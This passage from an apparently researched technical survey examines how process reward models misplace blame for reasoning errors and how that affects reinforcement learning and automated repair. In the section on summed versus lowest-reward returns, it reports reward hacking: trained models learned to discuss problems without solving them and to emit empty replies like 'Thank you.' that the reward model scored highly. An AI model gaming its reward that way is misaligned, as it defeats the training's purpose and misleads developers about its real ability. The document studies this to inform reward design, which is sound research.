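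| Source of labels | Grade-school: errors located | Grade-school: sound passed | Olympiad: errors located | Olympiad: sound passed | Average F1, all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4% | 95.9% | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the researchers' own data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
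| People (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| SCAN | 72.9% | 90.7% | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |
| Noise-aware method | 65.5% | 95.1% | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
| Rollouts and judge in agreement | 72.0% | 96.4% | 55.7% | 85.5% | 73.5 |

The two PRMs trained on plain rollout labels had opposite faults on olympiad problems. The one trained on Math-Shepherd, an early public set of rollout labels, passed nearly everything, while the other rejected more than half of the sound solutions. If those solutions had about nine steps, the second PRM wrongly rejected roughly 9% of sound steps. The scanning formula would then predict early blame in about a third of solutions with the error at step 5, or fewer if the false alarms cluster.

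SCAN and the noise-aware method improved PRMs' ability to find errors much more than they reduced false alarms. On the olympiad set, the noise-aware method's corrections raised the share of errors its PRM located from 12.6% to 35.8%, but raised the share of sound solutions it passed only from 60.1% to 60.5%. PRMs trained with either method still reject far more sound olympiad solutions than the PRM trained on human labels.

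The last row shows a different filter, with which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if its rollout labels and a 72-billion-parameter judge placed the error at the same step. In an earlier trial with 860,000 solutions, about 40% met this condition, and a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Rollout labels are wrong when the completer recovers from an error or fails after a correct step, whereas a judge misreads a step, so the two will less often agree on the same wrong location. A consistent, well-hidden error could still mislead both.

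### Low scores at the final step

Some PRMs' scores seem to depend more on the final answer than on the steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from a Qwen model, scored them with several PRMs and recorded which step received the lowest score. For EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest-scoring step was the final one in more than 40% of responses. The share was much lower for the PRMs the researchers trained on filtered data.

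This is weaker evidence of late blame than it looks. The count covers all responses, including correct ones with no error to locate, and it doesn't compare the lowest-scoring step with a reference. Many responses were also wrong, since a majority vote among the eight answers was right for only about two-thirds of problems, averaged across the benchmarks. A PRM that gave a low score to every wrong final answer and located no earlier errors could therefore come close to 40%.

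These PRMs will often give the last step the lowest score. A developer who takes the lowest-scoring step as the error's location will then place the error too late, unless it is in the last step. The usual threshold rule may stop at an earlier step.

PRMs can learn this pattern from rollout labels. After an early wrong step, the completer may still reach the right answer. After the last step, nothing remains to sample, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out that a PRM trained this way is closer to a value model, which predicts future success, than to a judge of the current step. When they used PRMs to choose the best of eight responses, ranking by the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the lowest step score or the product of all step scores worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

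Rollout labels can't be the only cause, because the two EurusPRM models learned from labels on whole responses.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step test the same weakness. Rollout labels tend to miss these errors because continuations from the wrong step can still reach the right answer, as the solution did. On 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located 1.2% of the errors, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels and 56.0% for the one trained on filtered labels.

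### A bias towards passing steps

Many PRMs are also lenient, which means that they pass too many wrong steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, measured this by having GPT-4o insert errors into solutions that people had approved. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, added newer models to the comparison:

| Model | Sound steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
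|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% |

Part of the leniency comes from the benchmark's definition of an error. PRMBench counts redundant steps as wrong even though they don't make a solution incorrect, so a PRM trained to judge correctness can be expected to pass them. But redundancy and circular reasoning are only two of the benchmark's nine categories, so this can't explain most of the gap.

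Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of step labels are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. The gap arises because a flawed solution usually contains many sound steps before its first error. Standard training scores each step separately, so a PRM can do fairly well by marking most steps correct.

Rollout labels can be far more unbalanced. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 3.17 million steps from solutions to visual problems. With 16 continuations per step and the one-success rule, only 3.57% of the steps were labelled wrong. They argue that steps with very few successes are often wrong steps that the completer happened to repair. When they favoured solutions that mixed right and wrong steps, and whose steps labelled correct had high success rates, a tenth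 of the data trained a PRM as well as the full set did.

Imbalance is a plausible cause of leniency, but it isn't enough to predict how a particular PRM will behave. GenPRM-7B and Skywork-7B reject far too many sound steps.

To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same earlier steps. The loss is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

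where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the right and wrong steps, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The PRM improves by ranking the right step higher. To get more wrong examples, the researchers take later steps from the same solution and present them too soon. The share of wrong steps that the PRM passed on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. One possible side effect is that a PRM trained to reject premature steps may also reject a valid solution that skips some routine algebra, which would add early blame.

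### When leniency makes blame late

Leniency produces late blame only if the PRM misses the first error and then rejects a later step, so it isn't itself a bias in location.

This depends partly on what the scores represent. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for the whole solution so far, so every score after an error should be low. A PRM that follows this definition and misses the multiplication error in step 4 can still catch it at step 5, one step late. A PRM that judges only the logic of each step would have no second chance until step 8, and might pass every step.

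*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on where models locate errors. It used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions, then compared the errors' actual positions with those that several models predicted. The solutions averaged 8.7 steps, with the first error at step 4.7 on average. Uniform random guesses would have had almost the same average position, so guessing is unlikely to explain a clear shift towards earlier or later steps.

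The table compares their results with the earlier scanning model's predictions for an error at step 5. "Late or missed" includes cases where the solution ends before the critic flags a step.

| | Sound steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Predicted early | Predicted exact | Predicted late or missed | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% | 71% | 16% | 13% | earlier |
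| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% | 32% | 29% | 39% | later |
| o3-mini, prompted | 82.6% | 69.0% | 53% | 32% | 14% | later |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the shift for both PRMs. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels, rejects many sound steps and places errors too early, while the more lenient Qwen PRM places them too late. The prediction is wrong for OpenAI's o3-mini, perhaps because o3-mini's false alarms cluster in a few solutions. The size of the shifts is unknown because the comparison used overall distributions rather than the signed deviation for each solution.

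If leniency is the cause, a higher threshold should move late blame earlier but also produce more false alarms. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adjusts more selectively, by lowering a step's score more when the score is more uncertain. Its PRM estimates both the score μ and its uncertainty σ, then uses μ − 0.5σ. At a threshold of 0.5, a step with μ = 0.6 passes if σ = 0.1, because its adjusted score is 0.55, but fails if σ = 0.3, which lowers the score to 0.45.

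No threshold can separate wrong steps from correct ones if a PRM scores the wrong ones higher, as two examples from Xie and colleagues show. One solution contains a step with the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). A PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and no later step scored below 58.9. In another solution, every step was correct, but the same PRM gave one of them 40.3. A threshold low enough to pass the correct solution also passes the wrong one. After the label corrections and repeated training, the PRM gave the false claim 35.8 and the correct step 89.1, so a threshold of 50 rejects the first and accepts the second.

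## What misplaced blame does to step-level reward training

When a developer trains a model on a critic's verdicts, a misplaced verdict changes what the model learns to write. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the steps that earned reward more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to the result.

The simplest solution gives every step equal credit. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of attempts at one problem and scores attempt i as

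Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. This score, called the advantage, applies to every token of the attempt. If one attempt in four succeeds, each of its tokens gets about +1.7, and each token of the three failures gets about −0.6. The sound steps of a failed attempt therefore lose as much as the error does. Over many attempts these penalties partly cancel, because the same sound steps also occur in successful attempts. Nobody has to locate the error, so nobody can put it in the wrong place.

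Step-level rewards can teach more from each attempt, but they need a location.

### A flag in the wrong place

Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error at step 5. The developer gives +1 to each step before the one the critic flags, −1 to the flagged step and nothing to later steps.

| Critic flags | Steps 1–2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (error) | Step 6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
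| Step 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Each misplaced flag gives three of the ten steps the wrong reward. The flag at step 3 penalizes a correct step and gives the true error no signal. The flag at step 7 rewards both the true error and step 6, which builds on it.

A critic's average accuracy over steps can hide such misses, as the gap between step accuracy and first-error accuracy in *AgentProcessBench* suggests.

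### Adding rewards up or counting only the lowest

Training algorithms usually credit a step with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. The standard rule adds them up, so the return of step t in a solution of n steps is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

(Many algorithms also shrink distant rewards, which this example ignores.) Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed counting only the lowest reward. If w is the step with the lowest reward, then

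Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w.

The two rules turn the same flags into very different returns:

| Rule | Critic flags | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 (error) | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Step 5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | Step 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | Step 7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Lowest | Step 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lowest | Step 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest | Step 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

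Whether a late or an early flag does more harm depends on how the step rewards are combined. When they are added up, the late flag does more harm because it lets the model gain from the error, raising the return of the opening step from 3 to 5. When only the lowest reward counts, the early flag does more harm because it leaves the error unpenalised, while the late flag still penalises it.

The lowest-reward rule also penalizes every sound step before the flagged one, much as equal credit would, and those steps have to regain the lost credit from successful attempts. If a PRM gives its lowest score to the last step, as several public PRMs often do, every step gets the same return, so the returns no longer show where the PRM placed the error.

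Cheng and colleagues tested both rules. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 before training. With the lowest-reward rule, training remained stable for 200 updates and the model reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 when the researchers rewarded only right answers. (The five scores published for the 49.3 actually average 48.3, so the two methods may have tied.)

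Summing the rewards caused this collapse, not misplaced blame. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a problem about rotating a complex number around a point, the PRM gives low scores to the steps that are wrong. But three opening steps that only discuss the problem score well, and summing made them more likely and the attempted solution less likely. The model learned to discuss problems without solving them. The experiment shows that summed rewards are easy to exploit even when a PRM locates errors sensibly.

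The lowest-reward rule delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Around the 270th update, the model trained on PRM scores alone began giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", which the PRM scored highly. Supplying the right answers to a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the average score to 53.3, though nearly all the gain came from one of the five tests.

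Researchers who score agents also have to choose how to combine scores. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by comparing its probability under the trained model and under the model before training. The researchers can sum these scores over a run, average them or take an extreme one. Plain sums can favour long runs, and the researchers pick whichever rule works best on each task.

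### Restarting at the blamed step

A developer can also use a critic's verdict to decide where the model should try again, without rewarding or punishing any step on the critic's word. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, built a training method on this idea after their study of models that locate their own errors. They call it Self-Reset Policy Optimization, or SRPO:

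1. The model attempts a problem until one attempt fails.
2. It reads the failed attempt and names the first wrong step.
3. The program keeps the steps before that one and samples four continuations.
4. It computes advantages within this group of four and updates the model only on the newly written steps.

Four complete attempts at the same problem form another group, which the program scores as in GRPO. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) differs only in that the program picks the restart step at random.

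The update doesn't use the failed attempt, so a sound step that the model wrongly blames isn't penalized directly. In the ten-step example, a flag at step 3 makes the model rewrite two sound steps before it can retry step 5. A late flag, such as one at step 7, mostly wastes the restart in this method because it keeps the error in place. The update skips the kept steps, so training doesn't reinforce the error, but the four continuations have to fix it or work around it. If all four fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

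#### Why a well-aimed restart should help

Samanta and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler training algorithm that compares random restarts with restarts chosen by a perfect oracle. A point in a solution is *improvable* if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least τ above what the model usually achieves from there. Let p be the share of the points the model visits that are improvable. One round of training then has these guarantees:

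| | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | N₀/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8HR) |
| Restarts at improvable points | N₀/τ² | τ²p/(16HR) |

H is the number of steps, R is the largest reward for one step, and N₀ stands for the factors common to both rows. If one point in ten can be improved, the oracle reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100 and makes the guaranteed improvement five times as large.

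Targeted restarts need fewer samples than random ones because they avoid points where no choice helps much. Including those points shrinks the average benefit from τ to about τp, where p is the fraction of points that can be improved, while the noise stays the same. If p is 0.1, measuring the benefit takes a hundred times as many samples.

The theorem assumes an oracle that never errs, so it doesn't measure the effect of a flag that is too early or too late. An improvable point can come just before the first error, or after it if noticing the mistake there would raise the model's chances of success enough. A late flag can therefore be a good place to restart when the model can catch its own mistake.

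#### Ten benchmarks and a programming test

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems, three times with each method, and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. These are the averages on four of the ten:

| | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, RRPO | Qwen, SRPO | OLMo, GRPO | OLMo, RRPO | OLMo, SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
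| StrategyQA | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| Materials science | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| Physics | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

With Qwen, random restarts alone (RRPO) produced 69% to 82% of SRPO's gain over GRPO on the last three benchmarks, so locating the error added fairly little. With OLMo, random restarts did worse than GRPO on the same three, and locating the error seems to have made the difference. But RRPO's results with OLMo varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points on CommonsenseQA, so one bad run could explain much of the gap.

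SRPO did not produce the best score with either model on olympiad problems, the kind used in its training. Qwen scored 26.0 on them before any training and 25.5 after SRPO, while OLMo scored 24.8 with SRPO and 26.1 with RRPO. RRPO also beat SRPO with Qwen on a recent student competition, by 7.8 to 6.7, and with OLMo on StrategyQA. The differences are small, but the pattern is odd, because if SRPO works by correcting the errors it locates, the clearest gains should appear on problems like those used in training.

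The results were clearer in programming. OLMo trained on 383 LiveCodeBench problems, and the researchers held back some of each problem's tests to measure progress. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO and finished higher, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Since SRPO and RRPO differ only in where they restart, this is good evidence that the restart location matters. The speedup in hours may be smaller, because the same number of updates took about 1.5 times as long with SRPO as with GRPO.

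#### How often SRPO restarted too late

Samanta and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.5 mark the failing step in OLMo's unsuccessful programming attempts, which averaged about 17 steps. About half of OLMo's restarts came after that step and so kept the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of the groups that began from a clean prefix, compared with 16.3% of those that began from one containing the error.

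OLMo was late in half of the restarts, even though its prompt, like the one in the earlier study, asked for the step where the error originated. The other half includes early misses and any exact hits, so late misses outnumbered early ones unless OLMo never hit the exact step. Whether this is a directional bias depends on where the errors were, and the reference steps come from a single model.

The gap between 28.7% and 16.3% may overstate how much locating errors better would help. OLMo probably locates errors best in problems it understands, which it would be more likely to solve anyway. Even if location explained the whole gap, making every restart clean would raise the share of groups with a success only from about 22% to 29%, because most restarts failed for other reasons. In one training run, 3.9% of the continuations from restarts succeeded at the first update and 12.5% at the last.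 Restart groups whose four continuations all had the same outcome taught the model nothing, and their share fell from 87.5% to 65.6%.

### Value estimates that drift with position

Training can also misplace blame when no critic flags a step. PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a value network to predict the final reward from any unfinished solution. In its simplest form, the advantage of token t is

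Aₜ = R − Vₜ,

where R is the final reward and Vₜ is the network's prediction just before that token. If the predictions drift up or down with position for no good reason, the credit drifts as well.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success throughout a solution, but the value network's prediction climbs from 0.2 at the start to 0.6 near the end. If the attempt fails, early tokens get −0.2 and late tokens get −0.6, when all of them should get −0.4. If it succeeds, early tokens get +0.8 and late tokens +0.4, when all should get +0.6. Either way, early tokens get 0.2 too much credit and late tokens 0.2 too little, regardless of what they contain.

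Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a drift of this kind. Developers often start the value network from a reward model trained to score only finished responses. This model gives unfinished text low scores, and the lowest near the beginning. The researchers found that this inflated the advantages of early tokens and that the trained model wrote shorter and shorter solutions, which hurt its results on hard mathematics.

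They also found that the final reward barely reached the early tokens. PPO usually multiplies that reward by λ once for each token that follows the one being credited, so its weight at token t of T is λᵀ⁻ᵗ. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 tokens and is below 1% after 90, while the solutions run to thousands of tokens.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value network on solutions from a fixed model, so that its predictions started out well calibrated. They then set λ to 1 for the value network and kept a lower λ for updating the model. On AIME, a competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.6 with ordinary PPO, 35.8 with GRPO and 41.9 with PPO plus both changes. *VAPO* (2025) describes a later method that uses both changes.

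In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that a value network's average error grew as solutions progressed. They measured the error by comparing the network's prediction for each step with an estimate of the step's true value from 256 sampled continuations. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, which lets the network rely on memory, while later steps vary more. Because this finding concerns the size of the errors, it doesn't show whether late steps get too much blame or too little. For most of the training, the network was also close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

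Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's value network with the average result of nine sampled continuations from each step. These estimates became more accurate towards the end of a solution, because there were fewer ways the model could continue. Each update took longer than in PPO, but a small model trained this way reached PPO's best score in a third of the time.

GRPO has no value network to drift, but it uses the success rate from the start of the problem as the baseline for every token. *GRPO-λ* (2025) proves an upper bound on the error from this shortcut. The bound grows with the token's position, but the actual error need not.

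The problem persists in recent work. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether PPO's value network could predict just the direction in which a stretch of a solution changed the chance of success. It was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one case, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the network predicted a slight rise.

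Their remedy has the network predict the change at each token and add the changes up:

Vₜ = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ),

where cᵢ is the network's output at token i and σ converts the total into a probability. With the same model and loss function, this improved the network's judgement of rises and falls only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Yet it raised average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Such large gains probably owe more to better predictions overall than to better blame for particular steps. VAPO, which includes the earlier fixes, scored below PPO on the smaller model and level with it on the larger one. Even with the new method, the prediction error still grew towards the end of a solution.

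### Random misses against biased ones

Random mistakes can cancel over many solutions, while a consistent lean adds up. To see how much this matters, suppose three critics judge many copies of the ten-step solution and each names step 5 in 40% of cases. When they miss, they name step 3 or step 7. The table shows the average signal that each critic would give:

| Critic's misses | Reward at step 3 (sound) | Reward at step 5 (error) | Lowest-reward return at step 5 |
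|---|---|---|---|
| Half early, half late | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| All late | +1.0 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| All early | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With separate step rewards, only the balanced critic rewards the sound step and punishes the error. The late critic must be right more than half the time to punish the error on average, and the early critic needs the same accuracy to avoid punishing step 3. The balanced critic needs to be right only a third of the time. Summed returns at step 5 equal the rewards shown. Under the lowest-reward rule, however, the late critic punishes the error more strongly than the balanced critic does, so the balanced critic isn't always better.

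Spreading the misses over several steps helps the early critic but not the late one. If the early critic's flags fall equally often on steps 1 to 4, the average reward at step 3 returns to +0.4. With the late critic, the error at step 5 is rewarded wherever the flag lands, because step 5 always comes before it. This is a reason to worry more about late blame when each step has its own reward.

A critic's early and late misses can average to zero and still distort training if they depend on the content of the steps. A critic that objects to every rounded number will discourage rounding, even if its other misses balance these in the average. A critic could also place errors too late for misread questions and too early for missing variables, which would teach two bad habits even with a mean deviation of zero.

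Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting sound ones. They prove this for a developer who samples many responses and keeps one that a PRM accepts. As the number of samples grows, the chance of keeping a correct response approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α),

where p is the share of responses that are correct and α is the share of incorrect ones that the PRM accepts. If p is 0.3 and α is 0.2, no number of samples raises the chance above about 68%. Rejecting correct responses only means that the developer needs more of them. But the result is about accepting or rejecting whole responses. A critic that flags step 7 when the error is at step 5 still rejects the response, so late blame doesn't lower the limit.

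Experiments on value estimates offer only indirect evidence. The sampled estimates of Kazemnejad and colleagues are noisy but unbiased, and they worked well even with few continuations per step. But they were also more accurate than the value network's estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bias. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a value network tolerates noise better than bias, but their published results don't isolate this either. Their run without separate λ settings has the same AIME scores as a run with λ = 1 throughout, so its lower score seems to come from noise in the model's updates rather than bias in the value network.

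### Has anyone varied direction alone?

No published experiment appears to have trained models on blame that was too early or too late while keeping accuracy and distance the same. The comparison between SRPO and RRPO tests aimed restarts against random ones, as does an experiment in *CausalOPD* (2026), which trains a smaller model to follow chains of cause and effect. In that experiment, training only on the text from the first wrong step onwards produced 18.7 points more correct reasoning paths than training on the whole response. Starting from a random step recovered 41% of that gain. Location mattered, but random steps can fall on either side of the error, so the result doesn't separate the effects of early and late blame.

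*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) comes closer to testing whether it matters if blame falls early or late, because it compares correcting the first error with correcting the last. Its method puts corrected mistakes into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5 before the model solves mazes. Correcting the first error gave the best overall results, although correcting every error produced a valid-plan rate four points higher in one setting. This is only indirect evidence about misplaced blame in reward training, because the first and last errors are both real errors and the model learned only from its prompt.

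Researchers could test the arithmetic above directly with a simple experiment. They would take solutions with human first-error labels, keep those with at least two steps on each side of the error, and move 40% of the labels by two steps. One training run would move them earlier, another would move them later, and a third would move half each way. Researchers would do all three runs with summed rewards and again with the lowest-reward rule. If the arithmetic is right, late labels will weaken the penalty on the error most when rewards are summed, and early labels will weaken it most when only the lowest reward counts.

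## What misplaced blame does to automated repair

Automated repair uses a critic's verdict to decide where to cut a failed output. The usual loop has five stages:

1. A check, such as a test or an answer key, finds that the output is wrong.
2. The critic names the first wrong step.
3. The program keeps the steps before that one and deletes the rest.
4. The model continues from the kept steps.
5. The check runs again, and the loop repeats until the output passes or the attempts run out.

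When a critic blames a step before the actual error, the model redoes correct steps, which takes some extra text and carries a small risk of a new mistake. When the critic blames a step after the error, the error stays in the text the model continues from, so the model can succeed only by contradicting something it has already written.

### Clean and faulty prefixes

Samanta and colleagues built this loop into a method called Thought-ICS and used it to study models that locate their own errors. Averaged over models, a new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from a clean prefix as from one that still contained the error. The clean prefixes include those where the model blamed too early a step, because cutting there also removes the error.

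In the problem about parallel lines, Qwen 32B blamed step 4 instead of the flawed plan in step 3. The program cut the solution too late and kept step 3, so the model followed the same plan with a different vector and got another wrong distance. In the next round it blamed step 3, dropped the plan and found the right distance, 7.

As with the restarts in training, the factor of 2.7 probably overstates the benefit of locating errors more accurately, because a model can more easily both find and fix its error when the problem is easier. A fairer test would restart each failed solution once from before its error and once from after it, so that the problem and the mistake are the same in both restarts.

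### With and without an outside check

Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, when it used an answer key to identify wrong solutions. Keeping the prefix also reduced the tokens needed for new attempts by an average of 30%.

Some of that gain comes from having many attempts. The loop could run about ten times and stopped at the first answer that matched the answer key, which helps most when a guess has a fair chance of being right. The average gain was 32 points on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and 17 points on AIME, where a guess is almost never right. The researchers also report a majority vote over ten fresh solutions, but the vote didn't use the answer key. A better comparison would give fresh attempts the same key and the same budget.

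Without an answer key, the model has to check its own solution, and the average gain fell to 3.3 points. The six Llama and Qwen models gained between 0.4 and 2.4 points, and the two GPT-OSS models gained 10.4 and 11.1.

In a more elaborate version, the model answers questions about its solution without looking at it, then passes its criticism on to the next attempt. This raised the average gain to 6.1 points, but more than three-quarters of the total came from the two GPT-OSS models. Unlike Self-Refine, which criticises a solution and then rewrites all of it, this version keeps a prefix. It was clearly better than Self-Refine for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, by 3.7 points each. For the other six models, the interval around the difference includes zero.

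Self-checking also puts correct solutions at risk. On the first check, the models left 89% of correct solutions alone. Over all rounds of the loop, they left 74.9% alone, and the rate fell as the loop repeated. The rate could fall even if the models judged no worse, because correct solutions that pass leave the loop, and those that remain are increasingly the ones the model tends to reject. When the model rejects a correct solution, there is no error to locate, so any cut discards correct work.

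Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. If those rates held for every model, the loop would lower the accuracy of any model whose initial accuracy was above about 73%.

### Backing up a few extra steps

If a critic tends to blame late steps, the program can restart k steps before the one it names. Suppose a critic has these signed deviations (all the numbers in this example are invented):

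- −1: 15%
- 0: 45%
- +1: 20%
- +2: 12%
- +3: 8%

Suppose also that repair succeeds 27% of the time from a clean prefix and 10% of the time from a faulty one. Backing up k steps gives a clean prefix whenever the deviation is k or less. If F(k) is the share of such cases, the chance of success is

S(k) = 0.10 + 0.17 × F(k).

Regenerating extra steps takes more work, so the table also gives the average work per successful repair, measured in steps. It covers two cases, one where an attempt with no backing up takes as much work as 5 steps and one where it takes as much as 20. These figures include running the critic and the check.

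| Extra steps, k | Clean prefixes | Success | Cost per success, cheap repair | Cost per success, expensive repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20.2% | 24.8 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 23.6% | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 25.6% | 27.3 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 27.0% | 29.6 | 85.2 |

Backing up always raises the chance of success in this example, but it doesn't always lower the cost per success. Backing up one extra step lowers it only if an attempt already costs more than about 6 steps do. For a second extra step the threshold is about 11 steps, and for a third it is about 17.

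The table also leaves out the chance that the model gets a sound step wrong when redoing it. Suppose the 27% applies only to a restart exactly at the error, and the model redoes each discarded sound step correctly with probability s. Backing up one step raises the chance of success only if s is above about 78%, and backing up a second step helps only if s is above about 90%. A developer should therefore measure k on failed outputs from the same task, and should not back up any extra steps for a critic that mostly blames early steps.

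*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar but more formal rule. The method uses runs with known errors to set a threshold, then returns a set of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, here 80%. The program restarts at the first step in the set. The paper compared this with restarting at the single most suspicious step, using failed runs by teams of agents on grade-school math problems, with one planted error per run.

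The results give little support for restarting from an earlier step. When errors were mostly in the middle of the run, restarting at the most suspicious step removed the error in 86% of cases and repaired 67% of runs. With one way of building the sets, restarting removed the error in 95% of cases but repaired only 59% of runs. With another, which kept the steps in each set consecutive, it removed the error in 81% of cases and repaired 68% of runs. With 100 runs per test, chance could explain these differences in repair. The prompt also included the failed attempt and an instruction to avoid its mistakes, which may have helped the agents recover even when the error remained.

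### Restarting the same runs from different points

Experiments on agents come closer to the fair test, because researchers can return a device or program to an earlier state. For *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) recorded failed runs by agents that operate phones and marked the first error in each. They then had 16 agents take over 312 of these runs, either just before the error or just after it. The agents also tried the same tasks from scratch. Averaging the published scores gives:

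| Starting point | Average success |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 53.7% |
| Just before the first error | 48.3% |
| Just after the first error | 42.1% |

Restarting one step too late lowered performance by about six points, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the factor of 2.7. However, the benchmark includes only errors from which an agent can recover, and a phone agent can often press "back", while a model continuing a text has to keep its prefix.

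Of the 16 agents, 12 did better starting from scratch than continuing from the clean prefix, so preserving sound work doesn't always help. One likely reason is that most of these histories came from other agents, whose approach they might not have chosen.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found the opposite when an agent resumed its own runs. They took desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and restarted it from the beginning, from one step before the error, from a random past step, or from a step picked by a language model. Restarting from any of the three points within the run beat starting over, though the advantage shrank as the agent got more attempts, up to five. The choice of tasks may have favoured resuming, because the agent had already failed all of them from the beginning.

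A late restart can also succeed often. *MASIF* (2026) replays runs by teams of agents from a step that annotators had marked as faulty, once with the step unchanged and once with it corrected. In four of seven set-ups, the corrected replay rescued substantially more failed runs than the unchanged one. But in a set-up with grade-school mathematics, the unchanged replay rescued 42.1%, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. Without the unchanged replay for comparison, a developer might have credited the whole 42.1% to the repair.

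Blaming the very end of a run, by contrast, leaves almost nothing to repair. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tried several methods on 536 failed runs by teams of web agents:

| Method | Attempts | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at the last recorded event | 1 | 1.31% |
| Restart at a random event | 1 | 3.73% |
| Start over with no guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart at an event with visible symptoms, with advice | 1 | 20.15% |

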